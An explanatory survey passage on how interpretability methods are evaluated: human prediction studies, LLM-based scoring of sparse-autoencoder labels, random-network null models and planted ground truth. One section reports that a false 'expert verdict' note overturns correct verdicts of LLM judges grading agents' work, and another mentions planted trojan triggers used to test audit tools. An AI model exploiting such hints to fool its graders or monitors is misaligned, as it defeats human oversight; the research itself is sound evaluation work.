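People can be unable to catch a model's errors even when the model is completely transparent. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see it. On ordinary apartments, the predicted prices were the same for everyone.

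People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-fact version, although following it would have improved their estimates. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see this rule corrected the error less than people who couldn't.

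Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload was the cause, because the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout. People who could see the formula also corrected errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model. This fits the DECODE study's advice to look at the evidence before the machine's explanation.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a language model's explanations of its answers helped people predict its other answers more accurately. They showed participants the model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. AI judges improved too, but how much depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the question.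 The weaker of two AI judges gained about twice as much as the stronger one, which could already predict more of the answers without explanations. These explanations were the model's own accounts of its reasoning rather than researchers' findings about its internals, so the result is only indirect evidence about labels for latents.

In November, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying people's understanding of model internals in *PatchLens*. They gave beginners a tool for running causal tests on language models and compared it with an existing teaching tool. The results from 61 participants were inconclusive about which tool's users knew more afterwards, though users of the new tool reported less mental effort.

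### What a correct answer can hide

People can find the right answer without understanding anything about the network. In Paulo and Belrose's task, the highlighted tokens in the intruder are random, so a rater might notice that they look scattered. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured a similar clue in a protein model, using an AI judge instead of people. The judge found the intruder 48 percent of the time when the number of marked positions in the intruder stood out from the rest, and 32 percent of the time otherwise.

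Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed how much such clues can inflate a score. Their 796 participants saw explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and chose the model they thought was more accurate. Those who saw random "placebo" explanations should have scored 50 percent, but on one version of the data they scored 60.2 percent. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose whichever model showed the smaller error on the example, which would have been right in six cases out of ten. Participants who saw explanations from SHAP, an actual explanation method, scored 69.5 percent on the same data, so SHAP's advantage over the placebo was about 9 points, not the nearly 20 that a comparison with 50 percent would give.

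Background knowledge can have the same effect. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their documents because early versions of the task required too much encyclopedic knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models making the predictions can also succeed without using the explanation. Comparison with a control group that does the same task with no explanation, or with a random one, shows how much the explanation contributed to the score.

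Prediction tasks also favour simple features. Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which examples activate it. A latent that handles only part of a concept, such as one of the pair needed to represent mild temperatures, might fail this test even if the network depends on it. A low score can mean that a latent is meaningless or that its meaning is too complicated to pick up from four passages. A team that chose between SAEs by this score alone would tend to pick the one with simpler latents.

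An easy task can also fail to expose a wrong label. If four passages mention coffee and the intruder is about football, people will find the intruder whether they think the latent represents coffee or the letters "coff". An intruder about a coffin would distinguish the two labels, but one chosen at random will rarely be about a coffin.

Finally, a person might predict perfectly when a unit is active even if it has no effect on the rest of the network. Paulo and Belrose note that tests based on predicting activations are entirely correlational. They also describe an earlier attempt to replace a model's real latent activations with predicted ones as the model ran. If the predictions had captured what mattered, the model should have worked almost as well as before, but the results were mostly negative. Researchers could ask people to predict effects instead, for example by amplifying a latent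 and having people choose which of two continuations the model then produced.

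## Scoring explanations with language models

Paulo and Belrose could search for intruders in 56 latents themselves, but a single sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000, so researchers who want to cover them all use language models. One model writes a label from examples, another uses the label to predict when the latent is active, and a program compares the predictions with the recorded activations. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but people choose the examples, the prompts and the pass mark, and those choices greatly affect the scores.

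### From examples to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that many later studies use. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they gave an explainer model 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and asked it for a description. They estimate that labeling a million latents this way would cost $200. Scoring can cost much more than labeling. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, or less than ten cents each, and $45 of that went to scoring.

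The choice of text determines which latents can be labeled. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, 15 percent never activated on the team's sample. That share fell to 1 percent with text closer to the SAE's training data.

The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the strongest examples, the labels were short and specific but missed much of what the latent responded to. When they sampled evenly from ten levels of activation, some labels became too broad to be useful. Random sampling covered more of the latent's behaviour but sometimes missed its strongest examples.

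### How the scores work

In simulation, the method that Bills and colleagues used, a model sees the label and a passage and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Take the latent that responds to the letters "coff" but has the label "references to coffee", and suppose that its activations on the six words of "She drank coffee beside the coffin" are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 6. A simulator that relies on the label might predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. With a for the actual values, p for the predicted ones, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the score is

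r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²) = 56.7 / √(67.3 × 83.3) = 0.76

If the sentence had ended with "window" instead of "coffin", the score would have been a perfect 1, although the label would have been just as wrong. Predicting 10 instead of 8 does not lower the score, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged.

Paulo and colleagues think it matters more to separate passages that activate a latent from those that don't, since fewer than one passage in 10,000 typically does. Their detection score asks a model for a yes or no on each whole passage. One way to combine the answers is

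balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages marked "yes" + share of inactive passages marked "no")

Suppose a test has ten active passages, nine about coffee and one about a coffin, and ten inactive ones on other subjects. A model that classifies passages using the label "coffee" would score ½ × (0.9 + 1.0) = 0.95. If five of the active passages were about coffee and five about coffins, it would score 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

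Fuzzing is similar but works with individual tokens. The test marks some tokens in each passage, and the model decides whether they fit the label. With the coffee label, the model should accept a mark on "coffee" and reject one on "drank". A label that names the right words but misses the context they must appear in can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both.

None of these scores measures what a latent does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found one latent that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases they propose an intervention score:

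S = average of [log P(label | text written with the latent altered) − log P(label | ordinary text)]

A scoring model supplies the probabilities. The score is high if the altered text makes the label easier to guess. Scores have to be compared at the same strength of alteration, because a strong enough alteration makes any model repeat a few words, which are then easy to describe.

A model can also score a label directly, as Jermyn did by hand with the 14-point rubric. If the model only reads the label beside the examples that produced it, its score only reflects how plausible the label seems. But a rubric can be part of a real test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called purity. A model rates how well each passage fits the label from 0 to 2, and a program then checks whether the passages with high activations are the ones that fit.

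| Score | The model's task | What the program checks the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | Recorded activations |
| Detection | Decide whether each passage activates the latent | Recorded activations |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether marked tokens fit the label | Recorded activations |
| Purity | Rate how well each passage fits the label | Recorded activations |
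| Intervention | Estimate how likely the label is, given some text | Text written with and without the alteration |
| Direct rubric rating | Give marks to the label | Nothing |

### High scores and wrong labels

Fewer than 1 percent of the original neuron labels scored well. A survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, reports that about 1,000 had a simulation score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at 1,700.

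Huang and colleagues took 300 of these high scorers and gave the labels more chances to fail. They had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for whatever actually activated the neuron, and had the model decide whether it fitted the label. When they checked the sentences by hand, more than 95 percent were valid, and they removed the rest. They then calculated

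precision = share of phrases fitting the label that activate the neuron = 0.64

recall = share of activating phrases that fit the label = 0.50

About a third of what these labels covered did not activate the neuron, and the labels missed half of what did. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. The labels did carry information. On a measure that combines precision and recall, they averaged 0.56 when paired with their own neurons and scored zero when paired with random ones.

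Among the 300, this combined measure had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weak over such a narrow range, so the simulation score could still be useful for telling good labels from terrible ones. But the result does suggest that a label scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.8.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. The original test used ten passages: the five that activated the neuron most and five at random. Suppose that a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". All of the top five passages will contain "2000". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones exposes the mistake is

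1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or half a percent. The coffee label would survive for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues also ran causal tests, copying one neuron's activation between prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles in their labels. As the researchers themselves suggest, this may be partly because the model represents a year across many neurons. Whatever the reason, anyone who tried to edit the model through one of those neurons would not get the effect they expected from its label.

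### Units with several meanings

A single label can't fully describe a unit with several meanings. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each unit five labels. They collect 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of its activations, sort them into five groups by similarity of meaning, and have a language model label each group from the 20 passages that activate the unit most strongly. An earlier analysis had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. Its PRISM labels covered personal opinions, quantities and the words "a" and "an".

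To score a label, a language model writes ten texts that fit it, and the program compares the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts:

AUC = pairs in which the fitting text activates the unit more / all pairs of one fitting and one random text

A useless label should score about 0.5. The comparison methods in the table give one label per unit.

| Units | Earlier method | PRISM, average label | PRISM, best of five |
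|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

For neurons, PRISM's best label scored much higher than the earlier single label, but the comparison favors PRISM because picking the highest of five scores would raise the result even if the labels were no better. A fairer test would pick the best label on one set of texts and score it on another. The average PRISM label was no better than the earlier single label.

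PRISM brought no gain for SAE latents, perhaps because they have fewer meanings than neurons, as SAEs are designed to achieve. But that wouldn't explain the average score of 0.43, which is worse than chance. The scoring formula may be partly responsible, because as published it gives no credit for ties, and a latent is often exactly zero on both texts.

### Good scores without the label

A scorer can sometimes get the right answer from the way a test is built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels and scores. For 500 latents in GPT-2 Small, the active passages were 17 tokens long, and 91 percent of them had their strongest activation on the ninth token. The marks in the inactive passages almost never fell there. Chen therefore tried answering "yes" only if the ninth token was marked, a rule that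 uses neither the label nor the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models that had done the scoring averaged 0.838.

The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code. If the marks in inactive passages had been placed at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule, which scored 0.969, only counts the marks, so their positions don't affect it.

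The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut. It would have given them scores close to 0.98, and they rarely gave the ninth-token rule's answer in the few cases where the rule is wrong. Chen also had one model score 49 latents with and without the position clue. The average score was lower without it, but the ranking stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so the published rankings may well be sound. Still, the score of 0.838 on its own is poor evidence that a label is good, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

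Simulation has a similar weakness, because a simulator can score fairly well by recognising the right passages without identifying which tokens matter. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was not given the order, so it could not have used this shortcut.

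A good control is to give the scorer another latent's label. Chen did this on new passages cut at random points. One commercial model scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and a smaller open-weight model scored 0.194 and 0.019. These gaps are much better evidence that the labels help than a high score alone. They don't show that the SAE found anything the network learned, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar scores for SAEs with some parts frozen at random values.

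### Choices that move the score

van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on four choices: the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the label. For each choice, they calculated an intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

A value of 1 means that each latent keeps its score whatever the researcher chooses. A value near 0 means that changes within a latent's own score swamp the differences between latents, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. These are the results for Pythia-160M, a small language model:

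| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The second row is the most worrying because a different random draw from the same text should make little difference, yet it removed nearly all the information that simulation and purity gave about which latents were better. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as they would by chance. Fuzzing scores were also unreliable when only the wording of the label changed. Van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable score overall.

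A low ICC can also mean that the latents are all about equally interpretable, much as kappa falls when almost every item passes. Average scores were also more stable than individual scores. Across four sources of text, the average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688, although the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. An average detection score is therefore more reliable than a selection of the ten best latents.

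Comparing SAE designs is harder because the differences are usually small. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance in scores, and the design for less than 7 percent. A team that used only one draw couldn't tell whether a small gap came from its new design. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw, which takes little compute, and reporting how much the scores change.

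Researchers must also decide what counts as a pass. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* counted a latent as interpretable if the AI judge found the intruder at least half the time, when guessing would succeed a fifth of the time. The released code also records whether each latent met a more lenient standard, that the judge did significantly better than guessing, and 61 of 141 latents did. Both standards are defensible, but they measure different things. The researchers also changed which latents they sampled after an earlier comparison found no difference between stable and unstable ones. They explain that the earlier sample contained almost no clearly interpretable latents, which is a good reason, but they still made that judgment after seeing a result.

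### Checking the model against people

Researchers often justify a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new way to train SAEs, gives unusually detailed figures for this agreement. In its test, one model labels a latent from 15 passages, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, predicts from that label whether the latent will activate on each of 15 new passages. The score is the share of correct predictions.

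Three people repeated both steps on 30 latents, writing their own labels and making 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.8, 96.7 and 97.6 percent of the time (Jin and colleagues report an average of 97.3). But their scores for whole latents had correlations of only 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 with the model's, an average of 0.74.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A match of 97.3 percent leaves about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. Each one moves a latent's score by 1/15, or 0.067. If the 12 fall on different latents, the average squared difference between the two sets of scores is 12 × 0.067² / 30 = 0.0018. When both sets have the same average and the same standard deviation s,

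r = 1 − 0.0018 / (2s²)

With s = 0.058, r is 0.74. With s = 0.15, the same 12 disagreements would give an r of 0.96. An r of 0.74 is therefore expected if the latents' scores were close together, typically differing from the average by less than one correct prediction out of 15. They probably were, since the average scores for the two kinds of SAE in this check were both about 0.92. The judge can be good at individual predictions and still rank nearly tied latents poorly.

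The 97.3 percent agreement could also be misleading if nearly all the passages were inactive, and Jin and colleagues don't state what proportion were. In the one set of 15 passages for the judge that they print, about a latent for round shapes, six contain "round" or "circular". If that is typical, the agreement expected by chance is only 52 percent and kappa is about 0.94, so the match looks genuine.

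However, people and the model can agree and both be wrong about the latent. If GPT-5-mini's accuracy on these 30 latents was close to its usual 92 percent, it made about 36 mistakes in 450 predictions. Each person disagreed with it on only about 12 predictions, so each must have made the same mistake as the model in at least 24 of the 36 cases. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have coincided about three times.

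Human and model judges can make the same mistake. Jin and colleagues describe gaps like the one in the "sta" latent. A latent seems to respond to every word starting with "S" but doesn't activate on "short", because another latent activates on that word instead. A person and a model who see the same top examples will both predict that "short" activates the latent. The recorded activation will show that both are wrong, so the detection score is more trustworthy here than the agreement between its judges. In a direct rubric rating, with no recorded activation to contradict them, their shared mistake would seem to confirm the label.

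The main risk of choosing a judge for its resemblance to people is that it may share their mistakes. A model can score every latent instead of 30, apply the same prompt each time, and repeat the whole test with shuffled labels, but none of this removes a shared mistake. Switching to a second model is only a partial safeguard. When Jin and colleagues rescored everything with the larger GPT-5, its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one judge, but both judges could still be wrong.

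### When a judge follows a hint

Being told that an expert has already reached a verdict can also sway model judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that grade AI agents' work on tasks such as moving a database or fixing a program. These judges could run code and inspect the results. Four models judged each piece of work with and without a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed it and reached a confident verdict. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, and it overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts that had been correct.

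Three people then examined 97 of these harmful changes without seeing each other's answers or the classification that a group of models had made. By majority vote, they attributed 73 percent to over-trust, meaning that the judge had found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion but then adopted the note's verdict anyway. They attributed 18 percent to a less thorough investigation and 9 percent to invented evidence. (The paper also gives the number of over-trust cases as 59, which would be 61 percent, but its other counts fit 71 cases, or 73 percent.)

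The three models' combined classification agreed with the people's in 74.2 percent of cases. The best model alone agreed in 77.3 percent, because the other two sometimes outvoted it when it matched the people's classification. Human judgment was again the standard for deciding which model to believe.

For one judge, a one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18 to 5 percent, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30 to 12 percent. Some of those corrections had come from better investigation, so simply telling a judge to disregard other opinions also loses some useful corrections.

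These judges graded agents' work, and nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to labels for latents. The danger also depends on how the label is scored. In detection, the model is supposed to take the label at face value, because a bad label will then fail to match the activations. In a direct rubric rating, taking the label at face value would hide its faults. Marks could easily rise if the prompt mentions that an expert wrote the label or that it scored well elsewhere. The DECODE study recommends showing people the evidence first, which would be a sensible precaution here too.

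### Scoring an explanation by its forecasts

Detection measures whether a label helps to predict activations. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, apply a similar idea to the outcomes of experiments. They studied AI agents that propose changes to machine-learning systems and explain why each change should work. A separate model forecasts the outcome three times: with only a description of the experiment, with the matching explanation added, and with an explanation borrowed from another case. They then calculate

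gain over description = error with description only − error with matching explanation

gain over borrowed explanation = error with borrowed explanation − error with matching explanation

An explanation earns credit if both gains are positive. The second one guards against explanations that help merely by adding relevant-sounding text.

To check that the method could detect a good explanation, the researchers wrote true and false explanations for 40 artificial tasks. The forecaster predicted how much a classifier's accuracy would change if it could also use squared terms, which help a great deal when the underlying pattern is curved and not at all when it is straight. The true explanation revealed which kind of pattern the task had, and the false one gave the wrong mechanism. The forecaster's average error, in percentage points of accuracy, was 6.4 with the description only, 3.8 with the true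 explanation and 8.2 with the false one. The false explanation was worse than none, which is useful because the test then penalizes explanations that are fluent but wrong.

The true notes nearly gave away the answer, so this result shows only that the forecaster can use strong information. In the main studies, which covered 336 cases, the agents' own explanations produced no confirmed gain. In one of these studies, on data about toxic chemicals, adding the matching explanation made repeated forecasts 64.5 percent closer to each other. A borrowed explanation had nearly the same effect, at 59.1 percent, and the average error hardly changed in either case. Because the forecasts became more consistent but not more accurate, there is reason to be careful about treating consistent automated scores as a sign of quality.

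The comparison Ning and colleagues made would also work for labels of neurons or latents, though they did not test any. A model could predict how the output will change when a researcher amplifies a latent. It would do this first without a label, then with the latent's own label, and then with the label of a close neighbour, as in the test McCann proposed for activations.

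## Testing the method where the right answer is known

A label can predict a latent's activations well even if the pattern it describes comes from the text and not from anything the network learned. Checking more labels won't reveal this, but researchers can test the whole method on a network where they already know the answer. They can randomise the weights, so that any report of learned computation must be false, or build a mechanism or behaviour into the network and see whether the method finds it.

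### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

A network with random weights is a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed finding should be absent. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used one to test the heatmaps that Leavitt and Morcos later criticised. Their reasoning is easiest to follow for a model with two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient method explains an output by how much it changes when each input changes. Here that gives (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different explanation. If a method's explanation stays the same whatever the weights are, it can't help anyone understand or debug the model.

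The team replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, block by block, starting at the output, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original one. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so their heatmaps should have differed from those of a network that had learned real categories.

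Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, one of the methods in the HIVE study. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces an output back to the image, gave almost the same map no matter how many weights were random.

Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and one that multiplies the gradient by the input, show how visual inspection can mislead. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several blocks. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline appears whatever the network computes, and a person looking at the map might well conclude that the network had detected the bird. But each pixel in these maps also has a sign, which indicates whether it counted for or against the answer. When the comparison included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

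A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results depend on the task. It used images with multiple objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered and passed the test, because its maps looked different from those of a random network. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless. If a photograph contains a single bird, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both show the bird, so a null model works best on inputs where the two maps should differ.

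### Readable latents in random transformers

Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a network with shuffled weights to test whether latents are readable only because the text is readable. Some of the latents detected single tokens, such as "span" or "file", and others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX or code. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone contains.

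That conclusion rested on the researchers' own reading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead used automated scores and studied larger models. They trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, they picked 100 latents at random, had a language model label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, which tests whether marked tokens fit a label.

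| Version of the network | Label scores in the largest model | How widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | More widely in later layers |
| All weights random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Similar to trained | Narrowly |
| The same, but with the trained token embeddings kept | Similar to trained | Narrowly |
| As it was before training | Similar to trained | Narrowly |
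| Trained, but with random noise as input | Near chance | Widely throughout |

A network normally starts by looking up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In the control, shown in the last row, the team replaced that list with new random numbers every time a token appeared. No description of the text should then predict the activations, and none did. The scoring procedure therefore does not give high scores to everything.

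The title is stronger than the results support. In the smallest models, SAEs on random networks scored noticeably worse than SAEs on trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The small-model result agrees with what Bricken and colleagues saw in a one-layer model.

The last column of the table reports a measure that did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues took each latent's strongest examples and calculated

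H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on a given token, and the sum runs over all tokens. A latent that responds only to "file" has an H of 0 bits. One that responds equally to eight different tokens has an H of 3 bits. In trained models H rose from layer to layer, but in random ones it stayed low. The readable latents in a random network are therefore mostly detectors of one or a few tokens, like the ones Bricken and colleagues found by eye. "The word 'file'" is an accurate label that will score very well, but nobody needs a trained network to explain it.

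H can't replace the label score, because the noise control also had high H values. Its latents responded to many tokens for no reason. A high H is a good sign only when the label also predicts the activations.

There is a good reply to this whole line of criticism, and Heap and colleagues make it themselves. A random network may preserve real structure in the text. Suppose that z is a long list of the concepts present in a passage, nearly all of them zero, and that the input squeezes it into fewer numbers, x = Dz. A layer with random weights W then produces

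Wx = (WD)z

The same z is still there, so an SAE may be able to recover it. Real layers are more complicated, but the team's experiments with small random networks suggest that they preserve this kind of structure and may even strengthen it. On this view, the SAE describes a random network correctly, and the mistake is to attribute the structure it finds to training.

The reply seems right, and how much it helps depends on what the researcher claims. A researcher who claims only that a latent responds to Arabic script can be right even if a random network has such a latent too. But an equally convincing latent in a random network would refute the claim that the model has learned to recognise when someone is testing it.

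### Twenty random networks and a p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

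For a neural network, a researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the real network as one more draw, so p can never be zero. With 20 random copies, the smallest p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random copy does as well as the real network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is no longer significant.

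Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. They averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe did much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer did it do significantly better than probes on 20 randomised copies of BERT. Many researchers would have reported the first result as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. A random network's activations presumably still carry some trace of which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" are strong clues to its sentiment.

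Probes for a word's part of speech, by contrast, did significantly better on the real network in the middle layers, although this advantage was much smaller than their advantage over guessing. The test can therefore reject some findings without rejecting all of them.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With only 20 copies, one random network that does well by chance is enough to make a finding fail, and the real network's advantage grew in the later layers. Twenty copies are also too few to correct for multiple comparisons, the problem in the salmon study. This version of BERT has 12 layers, and a simple correction for 12 tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Reaching it would take at least 239 random copies. That is practical for probes but would take a lot of compute for SAEs, because each copy would need its own SAE.

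Méloux and colleagues themselves call the test "a very low bar". Suppose a network has two separate pathways, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit made of either pathway would easily beat a random network, so a researcher who found only one might wrongly report it as the mechanism.

### Randomising the tool instead of the network

Researchers can also keep the trained network as it is and randomise part of the SAE, to test whether the SAE has found the network's own directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this with Gemma, an open-weight language model. In its most successful baseline, each latent's direction started at random and could turn by no more than about 37 degrees during training. Labels for these latents scored 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The baseline also did as well as the ordinary SAE on a causal test, in which researchers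 edit latents to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others.

This "random" baseline still had room to learn a good deal. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02 (1 would mean the same direction). Turning a latent by 37 degrees towards a particular direction can raise its similarity with that direction to 0.6. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the causal score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. The test seems to detect some of what an SAE learns, though less than one would hope.

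In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues looked for better measures. They used image models and photographs that people had already annotated, for example with the colours and patterns of a bird's feathers. To compute their matching score, they picked the latents whose activity best coincided with each annotation. Latents can match an annotation by chance, and even an untrained SAE scores higher when it has more latents, so they subtracted the untrained score when comparing SAEs of different sizes.

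They then tested the matches on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image generator would give a bird with a plain breast a spotted one and leave the rest of the picture alone, and the team discarded failed edits. The score is

score = average change in "spotted" latents − average change in "plain" latents

where switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" latents switch on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "plain" latents switch off 40 times and on 10 times. The score is 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85, out of a possible 2.

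Both measures clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations. The image-pair score fell to nearly zero for the untrained SAE and the random activations. Three existing measures did not separate them reliably. One hardly changed, one worked on everyday scenes but not on birds, and one gave the untrained SAE a better score than the trained ones.

The two measures that passed are the team's own, and at least two of the others were designed to judge single latents, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge. Passing also doesn't make a measure reliable for comparing trained SAEs. For one SAE design on the bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while the image-pair score peaked early and then fell sharply. The right answers also still come from human judgment, so a latent that tracks something real gets no credit if the annotators didn't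 list it.

### Planting the answer

A planted answer avoids that last problem, because the designer knows what is there without having to look. The simplest version uses no network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated artificial activations in a 100-dimensional space, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. It then trained four SAE designs on them, each with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct target for how many should be active.

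When every direction was equally common, one design recovered 99.9 percent of them and the other three recovered almost none. Yet those three explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, which researchers might well have accepted as a good result. In a more realistic version, a few directions were common and most were rare. All four designs then explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones. On a real model, a researcher would see a respectable score and sensible latents, with no sign that most of the directions were missing.

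Planting a mechanism in a whole network takes more work. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know which component carries out each step. But compiled weights look unlike those that training produces. InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic networks, uses training to produce weights more like those of ordinary trained networks. Its designers choose a circuit, then train a network to solve the task and to respond as that circuit would when someone swaps activations inside it. In either case, a program can check a proposed circuit against the known one, component by component.

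Other researchers plant only the behaviour and let training produce the mechanism. One example is a trojan, a hidden rule that makes a classifier give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues planted trojans in an image classifier and tested whether interpretability tools could help people identify the triggers. The results depend on the people as well as the tool, because a picture the tool produces of the trigger helps only if someone recognises it.

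*Pando* (2026) trains a language model to follow a randomly generated decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. An AI agent sees some of the model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and has to predict the decisions on new inputs. The rule has to be in the weights because a tool could simply read it from a prompt. This design sacrifices some realism to provide an exact answer. *Pando* argues that failure is still informative, because a method that struggles in such a favourable setting is unlikely to cope with a real audit. Success would be weaker evidence, because real models may be harder to interpret.

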